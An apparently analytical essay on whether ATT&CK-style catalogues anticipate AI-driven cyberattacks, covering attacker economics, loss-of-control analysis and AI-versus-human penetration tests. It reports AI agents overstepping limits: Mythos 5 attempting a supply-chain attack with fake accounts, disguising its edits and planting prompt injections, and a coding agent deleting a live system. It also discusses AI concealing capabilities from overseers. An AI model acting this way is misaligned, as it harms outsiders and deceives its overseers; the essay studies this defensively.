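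One attacker might be a team that spends three weeks inside a single company, and another a set of agents that attacks 30 companies at once and finishes with each in an afternoon. If both used the same 26 techniques, their tables of techniques would be identical. A company could hire testers to perform all 26 over a week, detect every one, and still not know whether its staff could respond if they all happened in one afternoon. If the catalogue recorded the pace of the original attack, the testers would know to rehearse that as well.

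Anthropic could examine how GTG-1002 used Claude, but victims can seldom tell from their logs whether an AI made a particular decision. They can more easily establish the time between steps, and by sharing information they can work out how many of them an attacker targeted at once. Pace and scale are therefore better to record than autonomy, and they matter to a defender whether the attacker is a person or an AI.

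## The view that human costs left attacks out of the record

CISA and Anthropic emphasise different things, but both reason from past attacks. Another group of researchers has asked about attacks that nobody carried out because they would have cost a human attacker more than they earned. If AI makes some of these attacks worthwhile, defenders cannot learn about them from past cases.

On this view, a catalogue such as ATT&CK is a biased sample of the attacks that are worthwhile now. It records what attackers did, and they mostly did what was profitable. Profit depended heavily on the cost of human labour, which AI is lowering. The claim that ATT&CK records what attackers did is true almost by definition, because MITRE bans hypothetical techniques, but the claims about attackers and their costs need evidence.

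### Why some attacks never happen

In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), the Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley try to explain why most internet users come to no harm in a given year. This is puzzling because security experts often assume that an attacker will find a person's weakest defence, and many people have very weak ones. In a survey the researchers cite, 20% of users had chosen a pet's name or a significant date as a password.

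Their explanation is that an online criminal usually attacks many people and cannot tell in advance which of them have weak passwords, so the criminal pays for all the failed attempts as well as the few that succeed. In their model, an attack makes money only if the criminal can expect to take more from the whole group, after banks and other providers have stopped some of the fraud, than it costs to attack all of them.

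They give the example of a woman who has $100 in a bank account and uses her dog's name as the password. Suppose that 1% of customers do the same, that a program could find the dog's name online for 1% of customers, and that it could find the bank username for 1%. The attacker then gets into one account for every million customers attacked, and earns a hundredth of a cent per customer. If 100 criminals try the same trick, they all get into the same accounts and split the money, so each earns a ten-thousandth of a cent per customer.

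Anyone can think of this attack, and it would work on some people. But Florêncio and Herley write that an attack is "never seen at all" when it is unprofitable for every attacker. The woman is safe because too few other people share her bad habit to make the attack profitable.

Other research on attackers' costs supports this view. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) argues that attacks requiring effort for each victim reach only a tiny fraction of users, because attackers save that effort for unusually valuable targets. *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) uses two million attack signatures to study attackers' timing, and argues that attackers put off turning software flaws into working attacks because the initial cost is large.

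This research is mainly about criminals who want money. A spy agency may accept a loss on every operation, so profit is a poor predictor of what it will try. But it has a limited number of skilled staff, and AI agents can ease that limit, as they did for the China-linked operator in the CrowdStrike case.

The cost of human labour also does not explain every gap in a catalogue. Some attacks are missing because nobody detected them or because victims did not disclose them. Cheaper labour gives us no reason to expect more of these attacks, except where expensive labour also kept them rare.

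### What changes when labour is cheap

Suppose an attack has a 1-in-1,000 chance of winning $1,000, so each attempt is worth $1 on average. A person whose attempts cost $50 each would lose an average of $49 per attempt, so they would never try. A machine whose attempts cost $0.10 each would gain an average of $0.90 per attempt, or $900,000 over a million attempts. A catalogue compiled when only people could make the attempts would not include this attack, even though the prize and the chance of winning it were the same then.

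In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) apply this reasoning to language models. They calculate the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a weakness and building the attack. A program with 10,000 users is probably cheaper to attack than one with 10 million, but it isn't 1,000 times cheaper, so attackers have preferred popular software.

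The same calculation explains why attackers have had to choose between treating millions of victims identically, as ordinary ransomware does when it encrypts everyone's files, and studying one valuable victim closely. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to let attackers study millions of victims closely. They argue that if some attacks are profitable when a model does the work but not when a person does, the software those attacks would target probably contains many flaws that no person has looked for.

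To test this, Carlini and colleagues gave a model the code of 200 browser extensions, small programs that add features to a web browser. The model flagged 54 possible vulnerabilities, and the researchers confirmed 19 of them by hand, including three of high severity. Running the model cost $270, or $90 for each high-severity flaw. Because each extension had fewer than 1,000 users, an attacker would have needed to make more than 9 cents from every user to pay for the model, without counting the human work of checking its reports. The researchers concluded that the attack was very unlikely to be profitable at the time.

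They also tested how well models could find sensitive information in half a million emails from the energy company Enron. A conventional search tool cost $1.50 to run and found just over 300 passwords, with just under 70% of its results correct. Language models costing $60 to $100 to run found over 600, with more than 95% correct. One model also inferred from an employee's emails that he was having an affair, which a blackmailer might exploit. Running that model on the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars.

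In 2025, the argument that attackers would change their behaviour depended on prices continuing to fall. Carlini and colleagues had some reason to expect this, since GPT-4o mini found passwords more accurately than the original GPT-4 and cost less than a hundredth as much. Models have also become far more capable since then. GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on Zero Energy cost about $11 an hour, based on the median cost and time that AISI reported.

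Later findings fit the prediction about neglected software. For example, NOVA found thousands of unreported flaws, and ARTEX succeeded against ageing services. But the main change in both cases was the choice of target, and ATT&CK already listed the technique used in each.

This argument therefore gives a strong reason to distrust the record as a guide to who will be attacked and how often. It gives a weaker reason to expect techniques with no entry in a taxonomy, because some of the attacks that people found too laborious would also have to differ in kind from the ones they carried out.

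### Cheap labour also helps old attacks

Lower costs make familiar attacks more profitable too. Carlini and colleagues likewise describe language models as exceptionally useful for scaling up common attacks. Suppose an old attack wins the same prize of 1,000 one time in ten. Each attempt is worth 100 on average, so a person gains 50 after costs of 50, and a machine gains 99.90 after costs of 0.10. If the machine can make only one more attempt, it should choose the old attack, because the new one gains it only 0.90.

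This objection explains much of what responders saw in the autumn of 2026. But it holds only if targets for the old attack remain available. If 10,000 organisations are open to that attack, a gang that attacks 20 a week needs almost ten years to attack them all, while a set of agents that attacks 10,000 a day needs one day. After that, the agents can repeat the old attack on victims who have already paid, wait for new victims to appear, or try the attack that gains 0.90.

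If organisations follow CISA's advice and patch their systems, attackers will also have fewer easy targets and more reason to try something else. Patching still helps, because the remaining attacks are less profitable, but a record from the years of easy targets will be a worse guide to later attacks.

Competition and fraud controls limit the gain from new attacks. In the example, an attempt is worth 1 to a single attacker. If ten attackers all succeed against the same victims and share the prize, an attempt is worth 0.10 to each, which only covers the machine's costs. If there is a single attacker but a bank blocks 95% of the payments, an attempt is worth 0.05, and even an attempt by the machine loses money.

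Florêncio and Herley think banks' fraud detection already matters a great deal. They cite reports that criminals sell stolen login details for tiny fractions of the money in the accounts, which suggests that getting the money out is difficult. AI could make it much easier to steal the details without making it easier to get the money out. The cost argument is most convincing for attacks that people avoided because the work was tedious, such as reading thousands of messages, and least convincing where the obstacle was moving money or avoiding arrest.

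### Whether models imitate people

Another objection is that language models learn largely from human writing, so a model asked to break into a network may suggest what human intruders do, even if an unfamiliar method would now take less effort.

There is some support for this in *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems operating beyond human control. One of the 14 experts interviewed, a cybersecurity practitioner, said that AI-driven attacks had not yet looked very different, action by action, from attacks directed by people. But the practitioner also said that security teams don't track whether an attack involves AI, because it makes no difference to stopping the breach. Without those records, it is hard to know how similar the attacks are.

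Imitation also limits a model's methods less than it might seem to, because human writing describes many methods that people found too laborious to use often. A model could learn one of these methods and use it far more than people ever did if the labor were less of an obstacle for it.

The practitioner expected such a difference because human attackers have limited time, energy and motivation and so do the minimum, while an autonomous AI attacker would tend to do much more than the task required. Another interviewee thought early rogue systems might behave irrationally and replay patterns from their training data, and mentioned an AI that tried to submit fabricated research to an open-source project, which no rational human attacker would do. This evidence consists of a few experts' opinions and one anecdote, and direct tests of what AI attackers choose to do would be better.

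The objection that AI models imitate humans works better against the prediction that they will invent wholly new categories of attack than against the prediction that they will make rare methods common. Even a model that only recombined human ideas could use rare methods often enough to make the catalogue a poor guide to which attacks to expect.

### Attacks that only researchers have used

Security researchers have published many attacks that criminals never adopted. If most of them stay unused, defenders who prepare for every conceivable attack will waste their time.

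Florêncio and Herley give the example of researchers who showed in 2010 that they could defeat the PIN requirement on European payment cards. Criminals had little need for the method, because they could steal just as much more easily by using American cards, which European shops accepted without a PIN.

This shows that an attack can work and still not be worth using. But criminals ignored this one for an economic reason, which would disappear if every card had the same protection and there were no easier target. The long list of unused attacks is therefore consistent with the cost argument, but it also shows that the argument predicts little by itself. A defender can't tell which unused attack will become worthwhile without knowing why attackers have not used it. Falling labour costs matter for an attack that took too many hours, but not for one whose result nobody wanted.

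Unused attacks also make the problem of unseen categories easier to understand, because an attack missing from ATT&CK may already be known to researchers who have published on it. MITRE could add such an attack without predicting anything, if its rules allowed it.

### Starting from the losses

One remedy is to identify threats by analyzing the system being protected instead of past attacks. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and chemical processing have long had to prevent accidents that have never happened. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is one of their methods.

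An STPA analyst begins by listing losses that the people responsible would find unacceptable. The analyst then identifies hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to those losses, and turns each hazard into a rule about what must not happen. Next, the analyst draws the control structure, which shows who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback they receive. For every control, the analyst asks what would happen if it were missing, unnecessary, badly timed or applied for the wrong length of time. Finally, the analyst looks for why each of these failures might occur.

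*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA and two related methods to a generic AI company, reconstructed from public documents, that uses agents to write its own code. The analysts did not need a past incident to identify losses and hazards or to write rules from them. One of their six losses is that humans lose control over the company's code or infrastructure. One of their eight hazards is that the safeguards do not match what the model can actually do, and the resulting rule is that they must match it at all times.

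They turned to these methods because the usual way of estimating risk doesn't work for a loss of control. Analysts can estimate the risk of a cyberattack by using ATT&CK to split it into steps and giving each step a probability. Carlucci and colleagues found no comparable way to split up a loss of control, and no catastrophic case from which to estimate probabilities.

The analysis still produced specific findings. The published rules of AI companies describe someone who can expand a model's deployment, but no one with matching authority to reduce it. Carlucci and colleagues also question whether a 30-minute delay in monitoring is short enough, given how quickly agents act. Suppose an agent can delete a hospital's patient records in five minutes, and a reviewer sees its actions after 30. The review cannot prevent the loss. This is true whether the agent is faulty or following a criminal's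 instructions, and whether or not anyone has used that method before.

The parts of such a system can each work as intended and still cause harm together. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes this point about AI systems that operate exactly as trained. It also identifies badly timed controls as a particular problem, because people and AI can work at such different speeds. A list of attack techniques would probably not include either problem.

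But STPA can't replace ATT&CK. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that different analysts would probably find different hazards in the same material. A hospital also can't use STPA to predict how often each hazard will arise or what an intruder's activity will look like in its logs. ATT&CK is much better for that, provided somebody has recorded the activity.

A taxonomy built on attackers' goals can still depend on past attackers. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) organises threats to AI systems under 19 attacker objectives, which it describes as goals "observed across the AI threat landscape". A hospital can say which losses it wants to avoid without knowing what an attacker might want. Losses are therefore a safer starting point when attackers are unfamiliar, especially when they are autonomous AIs whose goals nobody may have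 guessed.

### Evidence before the first crime

ATLAS offers a different remedy by grading the evidence for each attack, from "feasible" through "demonstrated" to "realized", so that MITRE can include an attack before criminals use it. Cunningham and Dotter describe a filter that lets users separate emerging threats from mature ones. A busy security team can use it to see only what attackers have already done, and a team planning for next year can add what researchers have shown to be possible.

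This largely answers the concern of Strom and colleagues that theoretical techniques would clutter ATT&CK. In May 2025, Carlini and colleagues published their results on using a language model to search for flaws in obscure software. A catalogue of attacks by AI with similar grades could have listed this attack as feasible then, so defenders would have had an entry before it became profitable.

The grades show how strong the evidence is that an attack works, but not whether it is profitable. The attack on European payment cards could have stayed at "feasible" or "demonstrated" for years, alongside others that were about to become profitable. A catalogue could help distinguish them by recording the cost of each success and the date of the test. The entry for the browser extensions would be $90 of model time per serious flaw in 2025. Researchers could repeat the test with newer models, and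 defenders could start preparing as the cost approached what an attacker might earn.

Graded entries would have their own bias, because researchers also choose which attacks to study. They have reason to prefer an attack clever enough to publish over a dull one that would work a million times. A graded catalogue would still miss attacks that neither criminals nor researchers had tried, but it would miss fewer than a catalogue based only on criminals' attacks.

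ATT&CK still grows mainly from real cases. MITRE's October 2026 release added AI-enabled techniques and a campaign in which attackers used AI to breach Mexican government systems. These additions bring the catalogue closer to what attackers are doing, but they come only after someone has been attacked.

### Why some researchers still want documented cases

Bollinger and colleagues find serious gaps in ATT&CK but still recommend building its successor from cases. They point out that a misaligned agent already working inside an organisation can skip the stages in which an outsider studies the target, gathers resources and breaks in. They also propose a new tactic, "Capability Concealment", for an AI system that gives its overseers plausible explanations while hiding the extent of what it is doing. The closest match in ATT&CK is its tactics for avoiding detection, which were written with intruders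 hiding from security tools in mind, not an agent misleading its supervisors.

Yet they want a new AI-specific catalogue "built from documented cases". In June 2026 they knew of no confirmed, well-documented attack by a fully autonomous AI, so following their recommendation strictly would leave the most worrying categories empty until after an attack.

They have good reasons for caution. One interviewee warned that dramatic stories about AI may serve companies' commercial interests. Another wanted changes to existing methods to be based on how AI systems behave, rather than on theories drawn from human attackers. Without a requirement for such evidence, a catalogue could fill up with frightening stories, and defenders would have no way to choose between them.

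The recommendation is also less restrictive than MITRE's rule, because a documented case need not be a successful attack. Bollinger and colleagues give high priority to collecting users' transcripts of deceptive or disobedient AI behaviour. They also discuss a December 2025 incident in which an Amazon coding agent, given a routine bug to fix, deleted and rebuilt a live system and caused a 13-hour outage. There would be no reason to record this in ATT&CK, since there was no outside attacker, but it could be included in their catalogue as an early warning. The security evaluations that reached real systems in the summer of 2026 have since provided more material of this kind.

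Near misses can fill a gap in the record only if AI systems already behave in the relevant way and somebody notices. They are most useful for studying autonomous AI attackers, whose smaller failures may resemble the larger ones that worry researchers. They are less useful for anticipating an attack that is still slightly too expensive for criminals, because nobody will have tried it. Researchers can find such an attack earlier by testing it themselves and tracking its cost.

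## What counts as a new technique

CISA examined AI-run intrusions and reported no new techniques, but Guru and colleagues examined similar intrusions and reported behaviour that ATT&CK has no entry for. Both findings can be right, because the same attack can be old at one level of description and new at another.

### One campaign at four levels

GTG-1002's espionage campaign gets a different verdict at different levels.

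| Level | What the group did | Was it new? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Procedure | Connected Claude Code to ordinary security tools through its own framework | Yes |
| Technique | Scanned networks, exploited flaws, used stolen accounts and collected data | Mostly no |
| Orchestration | Let AI agents choose and order most of the steps, with people approving the main ones | Yes |
| Category | Stole information from companies and governments | No, by ATT&CK's scheme |

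The conclusion that the campaign needed no new category is the easiest to dispute. ATT&CK had a category for every stage of the theft, but it sorts behaviour by the attacker's aim and has nowhere to record who or what made the decisions. If that counts as a missing category, the campaign was new in the strongest sense. However, ATT&CK doesn't record this for human attackers either, so the gap is better described as a limit on what MITRE designed ATT&CK to record than as a kind of behaviour that AI introduced.

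CISA's statement about techniques mostly holds for this campaign. But MITRE's test for a new entry, whether defenders would have to detect or prevent the behaviour differently, doesn't clearly settle whether the campaign's speed qualifies. Some defences work at any speed, while an alarm triggered by hundreds of logins a minute would catch only a fast attacker. ATT&CK already treats timing as a technique in at least one case. The October 2026 table, reproduced in Rees's *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, lists Delay Execution among the ways to avoid notice. An entry for unusual speed could be justified on similar grounds.

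### Closed label sets

A closed label set is a labelling scheme in which every observation must receive an existing label. Suppose a birdwatching club's form lists 20 species and has no box for "other". A member who sees a parrot ticks the nearest match, perhaps the green woodpecker. At the end of the year, the club reports that every bird was one of the 20 species, no matter how many parrots its members saw.

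Guru and colleagues gave every observation an ATT&CK label, but they could have excluded behaviour with no ATT&CK entry before the labelling. They might have left out an account with very strange activity because it was hard to map, and their summaries of the other accounts might have omitted anything that didn't look like a technique.

Suppose the accounts contained 1,000 actions, and 50 of them were unlike anything in ATT&CK. If analysts gave those 50 the nearest label, they would report mapping 1,000 out of 1,000. If the summaries omitted the 50, the analysts would report mapping 950 out of 950. Both results are 100%, so we can't determine from that figure whether the 50 exist.

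Choosing detailed accounts was sensible because two suspicious messages aren't enough to classify an attacker. Guru and colleagues also don't claim that ATT&CK is complete. They are building ways to detect patterns that "don't map cleanly to MITRE", and their study that reports the complete mapping also lists behaviours with no ATT&CK identifier. They could see those behaviours only by looking at how a whole campaign worked.

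Software can also restrict which labels are available. According to Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19*, customers who write a rule in its security product can choose only tactics and techniques from version 19. *Constructing Multi-label Hierarchical Classification Models for MITRE ATT&CK Text Tagging* (Crossman, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) describes models built at the bank JPMorganChase that assign ATT&CK labels to text. Such models normally return only labels they have learned, however unusual the text is. Security specialists use the labels in later analyses, so a label chosen only because nothing better was available can mislead people who never see the original report.

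### Testing for behaviour outside the list

The simplest improvement is to let labellers answer "none of these". *MITRE ATT&CK Labeling of Cyber Threat Intelligence via LLM* (O'Brien, 2025) came close to this by testing whether language models could tell if a statement contained any ATT&CK technique before asking them for the technique's number.

A labeller might answer "no technique" for two different reasons. The sentence may not describe an attack, as in "The company has 400 employees", or it may describe one that ATT&CK has no good entry for, as in "The agent hid its real aim from its supervisor". Labellers need a separate answer for each case, since only the second could reveal a gap in ATT&CK.

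Analysts also need to agree with one another. Suppose a report says only that an intruder got an administrator's password from a server. One analyst assumes that the intruder extracted it from the computer's memory, and another assumes that it was in an unprotected file. ATT&CK has a different entry for each method. Both assumptions are consistent with the report, which is too vague to show which one is right.

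Researchers often measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by chance. The formula is

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the labellers did no better than chance. If two people disagree on 20% of passages and chance alone would make them disagree on 80%, alpha is 1 − 0.2/0.8, or 0.75. *CTI-HAL* (2025), which presents a set of hand-labelled threat reports, used this measure and concluded that the labels were reliable.

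A high agreement score can leave out disagreements if researchers calculate it only on passages that both people labelled. Suppose two people each find 100 techniques in a set of reports, but only 60 of the passages they label are the same. If they choose the same label for 57 of those 60, their agreement is 95%. If the 80 passages that only one of them labelled count as disagreements, it falls to 57 out of 140, or 41%. Unfamiliar behaviour is especially likely to be in those 80 passages, because one person may see a technique where the other sees nothing that fits.

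Commercial security products often assign different ATT&CK techniques to the same threat. Virkud and colleagues compared the labels from three major vendors and found that for 51% of the threats their products shared, the labels had no technique in common. Some of this disagreement is legitimate, because two products may detect different behaviors of the same malicious program. Even so, a company could change its apparent coverage of ATT&CK by switching vendors.

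Language models have not solved the problem either. When researchers had a model add ATT&CK labels to descriptions of software flaws, its agreement with experts was only about 0.39, where 1 is a perfect match. Adding those labels to the training data for another model gave no reliable improvement. Stronger models may do better. TTPXHunter, a program that labels threat reports, scored 92% on its developers' own data. However, a score like this measures how well a program reproduces labels that people chose from the existing list, so a program could score 100% and still fail to detect new behaviour.

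With this much disagreement, one analyst's answer of "none of these" is weak evidence that the taxonomy has a gap. The analyst may have forgotten one of the 706 techniques and sub-techniques in ATT&CK's main table. The evidence is much stronger if several people, working separately, give that answer for the same behaviour.

Researchers could use old versions of ATT&CK to test whether labellers notice when a technique is missing from the list. They would give the labellers an old version, along with reports of behaviour that MITRE added later. If the labellers still found a label for everything, their mappings of today's attacks would deserve little trust when those also left nothing unlabelled.

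### New behaviour and new filing

The main table of MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue grew from 222 techniques and 475 sub-techniques in version 19 (April 2026) to 227 and 479 in version 20 (October 2026). These totals poorly measure how much attackers have changed, because MITRE also revises the catalogue for its own reasons. According to SecurityWeek's *MITRE Unveils ATT&CK v18 With Updates to Detections, Mobile, ICS* (2025), the most significant changes in version 18 were to its advice on detecting attacks.

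The largest change in ATT&CK version 19 was to split Defense Evasion into two tactics. Stealth covers attackers who hide while security tools keep running, and Defense Impairment covers attackers who disable or disrupt those tools (Positive Technologies, *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update*, 2026). Most techniques kept their identifiers and only moved to a different tactic, according to D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28*.

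Even a technique listed as "added" may be old. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Techniques : Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog* lists Impersonation among version 19's additions, but MITRE had only moved it under a new heading, Social Engineering. Anyone who counted additions as inventions would wrongly conclude that criminals began posing as people's bosses in 2026.

The same release did add entries about AI. Query Public AI Services covers attackers who use a chatbot or similar service to research their targets. Generate Content covers material that attackers make to deceive people, with one sub-technique for text and another for images, audio and video.

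According to the Center's changelog, Generate Content includes material that people write themselves or pay others to produce. This fits Positive Technologies' description of MITRE as classifying behaviour rather than tools. Classifying this way keeps the catalogue short, but it also means that a rise in recorded use of Generate Content can't show whether attackers are using more AI.

Hermes Codex presents version 19 as formal recognition of threats from AI agents. The entry for the GTG-1002 campaign supports that description better than the two new techniques do, because a person with an ordinary chatbot could carry out either one.

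The changes also affect how to read Anthropic's results. Guru and colleagues used version 18, so if someone asked Claude to research a target, the analysts had to give the request an older label, such as one for searching public websites. With version 19, they could label the same request Query Public AI Services. The data would then appear to contain a new technique even though the attacker had done nothing different.

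### What version 20 added

MITRE's notes on version 20 mention "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques". Rees marks nine additions to the main table, matching the increase of five techniques and four sub-techniques. Two of the new techniques are Direct Prompt Injection and Indirect Prompt Injection. In a prompt injection, an attacker gives an AI system instructions its owner would not want it to follow. The attacker can type them in directly or plant them in something the system will read, such as a web page.

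The two techniques that MITRE added to ATT&CK in October are attacks on AI, though an attacker could use them as one step in breaking into an ordinary company. MITRE's earlier list of ways to run malicious code included neither. But ATLAS already covered prompt injection, and MITRE's description there distinguishes the direct and indirect kinds. So MITRE already knew about the behaviour it added to ATT&CK in October.

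Another addition, Anti-Automation Evasion, is in the Stealth column. Judging by its name, it covers getting past checks meant to block automated programs. That would matter to an attacker who uses AI agents, but criminals have run simpler bots for many years.

None of these is an entry for orchestration, and version 20 does not appear to have one that covers a whole attack. Rees explains that ATT&CK lists a technique in more than one column if it serves more than one goal. A technique for coordinating an attack from start to finish should therefore appear in both the early and late columns. None of the first eight columns, from Reconnaissance to Defense Impairment, contains one. Two of the nine additions belong to later columns, where an entry could at most describe how AI makes decisions during those stages.

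Searching ATT&CK for the word "orchestration" would be misleading, because ATT&CK has long had a sub-technique called Container Orchestration Job. It covers attackers who misuse software that schedules programs across many computers, and is unrelated to coordinating an attack.

The October release therefore doesn't seem to have closed the gap that Guru and colleagues identified in June. They said then that they were discussing with MITRE how ATT&CK could represent these behaviours, so a later version may cover them.

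### How long a new entry takes

The delay before a behaviour gets an entry depends on how specific the entry is. On 14 February 2024, Microsoft published a report on hostile groups' use of AI. Twenty-six days later, on 11 March, MITRE created a sub-technique for attackers who obtain AI tools, according to Y-Security's *T1588.007 Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a copy of the entry that cites Microsoft's report. Most users would not have seen the entry until the next release.

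The entry Query Public AI Services cites the same report, but MITRE did not publish the entry until 28 April 2026, more than 26 months after Microsoft's account. In the meantime, analysts could record that an attacker had obtained an AI tool, but they had no specific entry for using it to research victims. The new entry also cites a Google report from February 2026, so MITRE may have deliberately waited for more evidence before separating this use of AI from the broader entry.

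Prompt injection also took a long time to get its own techniques in ATT&CK. Version 19 mentions it in a sub-technique about invisible characters, citing a report from 22 January 2025. MITRE added the techniques on 13 October 2026, nearly 21 months after that report. Researchers had been demonstrating prompt injection since 2022, but ATT&CK's rule against including laboratory attacks would have kept those demonstrations out.

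MITRE can record a campaign sooner because it can describe it mostly with existing techniques. AI Era's *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)* describes how one operator used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to breach nine Mexican government agencies. The security company Gambit disclosed the attack in late February 2026. The attack missed MITRE's April release and appeared in the October release, about seven and a half months after the disclosure.

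Part of the delay comes from ATT&CK's release schedule. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *ATT&CK Sync* says that the twice-yearly releases quickly leave projects built on an earlier version out of date. Even if MITRE could write every entry instantly, a report that arrived at a random time would wait three months on average and six at most. Monthly releases like those of ATLAS would remove most of that wait. They would have helped much less with Query Public AI Services, because the release schedule accounts for at most six months of its 26-month delay.

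## Whether AI attackers choose differently from people

A more direct way to look for unfamiliar strategies is to compare what people and AI systems do when they attack the same network. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) did this on the computer science network of a large university in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*. A penetration test is an authorised attack meant to find weaknesses so the owner can fix them.

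### Ten professionals and an AI framework

The network had about 8,000 machines. Lin and colleagues paid ten security professionals $2,000 each and asked them to spend at least ten hours looking for weaknesses. They also tested six existing AI agents and their own framework, ARTEMIS. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model divides the work among other agents, and a separate checker tries to reproduce each weakness before reporting it. ARTEMIS had two versions, one using only OpenAI's GPT-5 and the other using a mix of models from three companies.

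Each valid finding earned points for technical difficulty and seriousness. The mixed version scored 95.2, second to a person who scored 111.4, and 9 of its 11 findings were valid. The GPT-5 version scored 53.2 and beat five of the ten people, though only 6 of its 11 findings were valid.

These scores measure success, and a program can succeed by using the same methods as people. Lin and colleagues found that ARTEMIS and the professionals followed a similar cycle of scanning the network, picking a target, probing it and exploiting what they found. They differed in what they did after a promising discovery. ARTEMIS immediately sent another agent to investigate, with up to eight working at once, while it continued the wider search. One of the professionals noticed a vulnerable directory server and never went back to it. But the strongest professionals were more likely to use a break-in to get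 further into the network, while ARTEMIS tended to report it and move on.

The people and ARTEMIS also each missed something that the other found. Eight of the ten people found a way to take control of a Windows machine through a web page that showed its screen. ARTEMIS works through text commands and struggled with the graphical page, so it reported some minor faults there and overlooked the serious one. On an old server, the encryption was so outdated that modern browsers wouldn't load the login page. The people who tried it gave up, but both versions of ARTEMIS got in because they didn't need a browser.

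Neither case is good evidence of a different strategy. A person with a text-based tool could also have reached the old server, and both break-ins would have the same description in ATT&CK. When Lin and colleagues gave ARTEMIS hints about four weaknesses that people had found and it had missed, it found each at least once. This suggests that it could carry out these attacks but had not identified the opportunities.

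The professionals also differed a lot from one another. Together they found 49 different weaknesses. Two of these appeared in most reports, but most of the others appeared in only one or two. If an AI system's findings differ from one person's, that is therefore weak evidence that AI chooses differently from people in general. For example, if any two professionals shared a fifth of their findings, an AI system that also shared a fifth with each of them would be as typical as anyone in the group, and one that shared a fiftieth would be an outlier. Two runs of ARTEMIS are too few to tell whether it is typical or an outlier.

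The software around a model also affects what the model does. GPT-5 beat half the professionals when it ran inside ARTEMIS. Inside Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, it stopped after less than 20 minutes and beat only two of them. Some of what looks like an AI's choice of method is a choice by the people who built that software.

### How a test can hide a strategy

Because students and staff depended on the network, Lin and colleagues barred both sides from attacking systems outside an agreed list, disrupting services or trying to trick staff. Researchers watched the agents throughout and could stop them. These precautions were sensible, but they prevented an AI system from deceiving an employee or attacking a supplier, even if it would otherwise have chosen to.

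The professionals were also imperfect substitutes for criminals. They worked as they would for a client, so they had no need to hide, sell stolen data or worry about arrest. The scoring rewarded technically difficult findings, whereas criminals would usually prefer easy ones.

Some of the similarity may even have come from the researchers' design choices. Lin and colleagues say they based the design of the framework's second version on a comparison between ARTEMIS and one of their strongest human participants, which could have made the program attack more like a person.

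Simulated networks can restrict an agent's choices more severely. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence on Anthropic's Mythos models, quotes AISI's description of its cyber ranges as having weaknesses "arranged into sequential attack chains". AISI scored models on how many steps of the chain they completed. These scores are a good measure of how far a model can get along a route the designers thought of, but they cannot show which route it would have chosen on an open network. Zero Energy, the newer range, has no deliberately planted way in, so it is better for studying that choice.

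### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AISI ran a test with far fewer restrictions. To compare two cyber ranges, it ran seven models on them a total of 122 times. The agents had to find a protected piece of data inside a simulated network. AISI gave them open internet access so they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. It did not tell them to leave outsiders alone or to avoid deceiving people.

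In 10 of the 122 runs, agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 did this in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol did it in one of 35 (3%).

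In the most serious case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people trust and install. It researched the maintainers of a public open-source project, submitted malicious code to the project and created several fake accounts to press a maintainer into accepting the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also tried to plant instructions that other people's AI coding assistants might follow. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

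ATT&CK can describe nearly all of this. It has long had entries for compromising a software supply chain and for setting up accounts under false identities. The exception is the planted instructions, a form of prompt injection, which ATT&CK did not list as a technique until October.

AISI's own mistakes make it harder to tell how freely Mythos 5 chose this attack. In a number of runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the intended limits. Its behavior in those runs may not show a general preference for going outside the limits. But AISI reports that the agent behaved the same way in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly.

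### The XZ Utils campaign

The attack closely resembles one that people had already carried out on XZ Utils, a free data-compression tool included in most versions of Linux. From 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work to the project. Other accounts, probably fake, complained that its maintainer was too slow and pressed him to share control. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and, in early 2024, released two new versions containing a secret way into other people's computers. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered it that March while investigating why remote logins were taking about half a second longer than usual.

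Both attackers tried to get malicious code into a trusted project, and both used invented people to wear down a volunteer. Mythos 5 may have learned this from the many published accounts of XZ Utils, or it may have come up with it independently, since pressuring the person who can approve the code is a fairly obvious idea.

The biggest difference is in patience. Jia Tan spent more than two years earning trust, while all the unsanctioned behaviour that AISI found took place within four days. The human attackers also came much closer to succeeding. Their greater patience may be surprising, because an AI system loses so little by waiting.

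Mythos 5 was therefore a new kind of attacker using a documented strategy. It was an autonomous AI attacker, since nobody had told it to attack the project. A defender who had studied the XZ Utils attack would have recognised the strategy, but would have had little reason to expect it from an AI system whose only aim was to finish a test.

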